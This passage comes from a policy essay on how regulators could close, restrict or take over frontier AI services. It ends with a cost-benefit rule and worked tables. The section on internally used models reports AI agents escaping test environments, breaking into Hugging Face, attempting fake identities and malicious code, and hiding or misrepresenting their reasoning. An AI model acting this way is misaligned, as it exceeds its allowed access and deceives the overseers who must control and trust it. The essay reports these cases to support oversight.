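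- A government agency or a licensed outside body would test and audit models. The authorities could halt the release, training or in-house use of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successor, and regulators could extend the wait.
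- The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of ability without matching safety and security.

The last principle comes closest to closure for inability, because it applies whether the developer cannot meet the standard or does not want to. It also rightly puts the burden on the developer, who would have to meet the standard before going on. OpenAI's leaders published a similar idea the same day. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes them as saying that progress past successive thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Neither company has said how anyone would demonstrate that.

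Amodei opposes a general pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". That promise depends on the company changing its own mind, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, notes that Anthropic had just raised $81 billion from new shareholders. The company has already delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend).

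Critics object to the plan for different reasons. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports mandatory audits but doubts they would be effective, because a developer could write one risk report to satisfy the law and keep its real assessment elsewhere. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

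Bills already before Congress contain parts of the plan. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to submit their most powerful models for testing by the Department of Energy before release. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make the very largest developers hire licensed outside organisations. These organisations would judge whether a developer's safety plan, if followed as written, kept catastrophic risk acceptably low, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* in the opinion newsletter amuseonx. That would fill the main gap in SB 53. The bill also allows emergency restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent, followed by a review. The newsletter's main concern is that too few organisations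 would qualify as assessors, causing delays that would work like a ban.

These proposals are unlikely to become law soon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House.

Academic proposals for stronger powers are older. In 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments might license the deployment of frontier models, and perhaps their development, while acknowledging that licensing could protect established companies from competition. A year later, in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers wrote that governments must be ready to halt the development and deployment of exceptionally capable systems until adequate protections exist. If a developer had no known remedy, the halt would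 continue until one was found. Someone would have to decide which protections were adequate, a difficulty that California's condition for Cruise also raised.

### What a withdrawal cannot reach

Withdrawal works best on a model that runs only on its developer's servers. If the developer has published the weights, it can take down the download page but cannot delete the copies that other people have made, so a recall would have almost no effect. A regulator can therefore act effectively on an open-weight model only before its release.

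Stolen weights pose a similar problem, except that nobody may know who has them. Wiblin calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing them from American companies, though this is only a suspicion. If it is correct, withdrawing a model could make things worse for a while, because the thief would keep it while people using it to defend their systems would lose it. Amodei wants auditors to stage cyberattacks on developers to test how well they guard their weights, which would be more useful before a theft than after one.

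A third limit is competition. WPXI reports Amodei's view that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than a year. If that is accurate, withdrawing one company's model would keep its abilities from attackers for only a few months, unless the regulator also withdrew rivals' models. That delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software. An EU order would also leave the model available to attackers outside the EU.

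### Models used only inside the company

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. For the article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They described models that were difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers would find a solution, and others wanted companies to stop training new models. One idea under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use.

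The sources are anonymous and the report gives no test results, so it is hard to judge how widespread or well founded these fears are. But neither company denied the account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out the weakness of the internal-only idea, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Recent incidents support Anthropic on this point, because an order to stop selling a model would not prevent them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, when no customer was using them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also had models escape from their test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create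 fake online identities and to put malicious code into a public software project.

Companies also get a lot of work out of models they do not sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and producing data, but which it had no plans to release. A developer in this position could obey a withdrawal order, lose the income from its customers, and go on using the model to build a stronger one.

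Article 93 is of little use against a model that a company uses only internally, because its strongest powers concern making a model available on the market. The AI Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission could perhaps argue that a model which writes most of a product's code is essential to that product. SB 53 requires summaries of the risks of internal use but gives the authorities no power to stop it. Amodei's proposal would give them that power. His company, Anthropic, is currently testing a much weaker measure, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

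### Alternatives to closure

Developers already restrict access as an alternative to withdrawing a model. OpenAI said in September that it would release Astra widely but limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen went further, writing that OpenAI should remove Astra from public use immediately if it could not guarantee safety, as The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports. His standard would probably require withdrawing every frontier model, since no developer can guarantee safety. Restricting access is a good way to prevent misuse when the dangerous ability is separable and the vetting works, but it is a poor safeguard against a model that acts on its own, because a trusted user can start an agent that then does something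 nobody asked for.

An outside administrator could take over an AI company much as California's administrators take over failing water systems. This would help if the managers were hiding test results or ignoring their own safety staff. It would not help with a hazard that nobody knows how to remove, and some engineers would probably leave. The role makes more sense after a bankruptcy, when an administrator could guard the weights, continue monitoring and check the buyer, which no agency is required to do for Character.AI. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic are a much milder measure, because they can look and report but not give orders.

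A bond could not fund a technical fix that does not exist, and nobody could calculate the right amount. Shavell's problem of the firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes would still arise in the largest disasters. Anthropic could compensate the victims of many ordinary disasters out of the money it raised in November, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Amodei wants companies to stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety regulations. But if no known precaution would have prevented the harm, the victims would have to argue that releasing the model at all was careless. A bond would be more useful for funding an orderly shutdown when a developer has run out of money.

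A wind-down plan for an AI service could name a fallback model and show that customers can switch to it, identify users such as hospitals that need help first, let people take their data with them, and set out who keeps or destroys the weights. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its older models were a fallback of this kind. Closing a care home safely takes months, but a regulator facing an urgent danger from an AI model may have only hours, so the developer has to write and test the plan in advance. A plan makes closure less disruptive and so easier for a regulator to order, though it does not reduce the hazard itself.

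The most promising alternative is a duty to show some capacity to remediate before release, similar to the test that new American water systems have had to pass since 1999. Representative Ted Lieu proposed one piece of it in September when he asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, "now and in the future". A fuller test could require a developer to:

- shut the model down completely, including agents already at work and copies on other companies' servers;
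- switch off a single function, or a single group of users, which Anthropic could not do for foreign nationals in June 2026;
- fix a newly reported jailbreak within a set time;
- return customers to an earlier model.

An outside tester could check all of these in a drill. Passing would not prove that the developer could fix a hazard nobody has seen yet, and a company can pass and later lose the staff it needed to do so, as some water systems do. Testing is also becoming harder. Mills' sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning, so a model that behaves well in a drill might behave differently afterwards. Even so, a developer that cannot turn off its own model should not release it, and regulators can check in advance whether it can.

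### When closure costs less

A simple rule can put these considerations together. Let *R* be the residual hazard after closure, *D* the displacement and *L* the loss that users suffer without the service. Let *H* be the expected harm from letting the service continue, and *A* the total cost of an alternative, including whatever hazard it leaves. The regulator should close the service if

*R* + *D* + *L* < *H*, and *R* + *D* + *L* < *A* for every alternative.

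All the figures must cover the same period and use the same unit.

A hypothetical model is good at hacking, and its developer has no reliable safeguard. Over the next six months, it has a 2% chance of enabling an attack that costs $20 billion, so the expected harm, *H*, is $400 million. If the regulator closes the model, there is still a 0.2% chance that someone uses a stolen copy for such an attack, so *R* is $40 million. Some attackers would also switch to a rival's model, which adds another 0.2% chance of the same attack, so *D* is $40 million. Closure would cost users $100 million.

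The regulator could instead limit the hacking functions to vetted users. This would leave a 0.5% chance of an attack through this model, and would shift half as much harm to other services as closure would, because most people keep a service they are happy with. Appointing an outside administrator would barely reduce the hazard.

| In millions of dollars | Remaining hazard | Displacement | Loss of service | Cost of running the measure | Total |
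|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Close | 40 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 180 |
| Restrict | 100 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 190 |
| Outside administrator | 390 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 410 |

Closure wins narrowly. Now suppose that rival models are better at hacking than the regulator thought, and change only the displacement figure:

| Displacement if closed | Close | Restrict | Continue | Cheapest |
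|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 180 | 190 | 400 | Close |
| 80 | 220 | 210 | 400 | Restrict |
| 280 | 420 | 310 | 400 | Restrict |
| 480 | 620 | 410 | 400 | Continue |

Restriction becomes the better choice over closure when displacement passes $60 million. Closure is worse than doing nothing above $260 million, and restriction is worse than doing nothing above $460 million. The first threshold is worrying because the difference between $40 million and $60 million corresponds to a rise from 0.2% to 0.3% in the chance that an attacker succeeds with another model, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. The regulator can conclude with some confidence that either measure is better than leaving the model alone, unless rival models are nearly as dangerous.

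The choice also depends on how much users lose from closure and how the regulator weighs a small chance of disaster. If a good wind-down plan cut the users' loss to $70 million, closure would remain the best option until displacement reached $120 million, twice the earlier figure. The rule treats a 2% chance of losing $20 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $400 million. Many people would disagree, because users can recover from a few months without a service more easily than a country can recover from a disaster. If the regulator counted attack damage double, closure would remain the best option until displacement reached $90 million.

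Displacement also grows as competitors catch up. If Amodei is right that American companies are only a few months apart, a closure that was clearly justified in January could be worse than a restriction by April, so the regulator would have to keep reassessing which is better.
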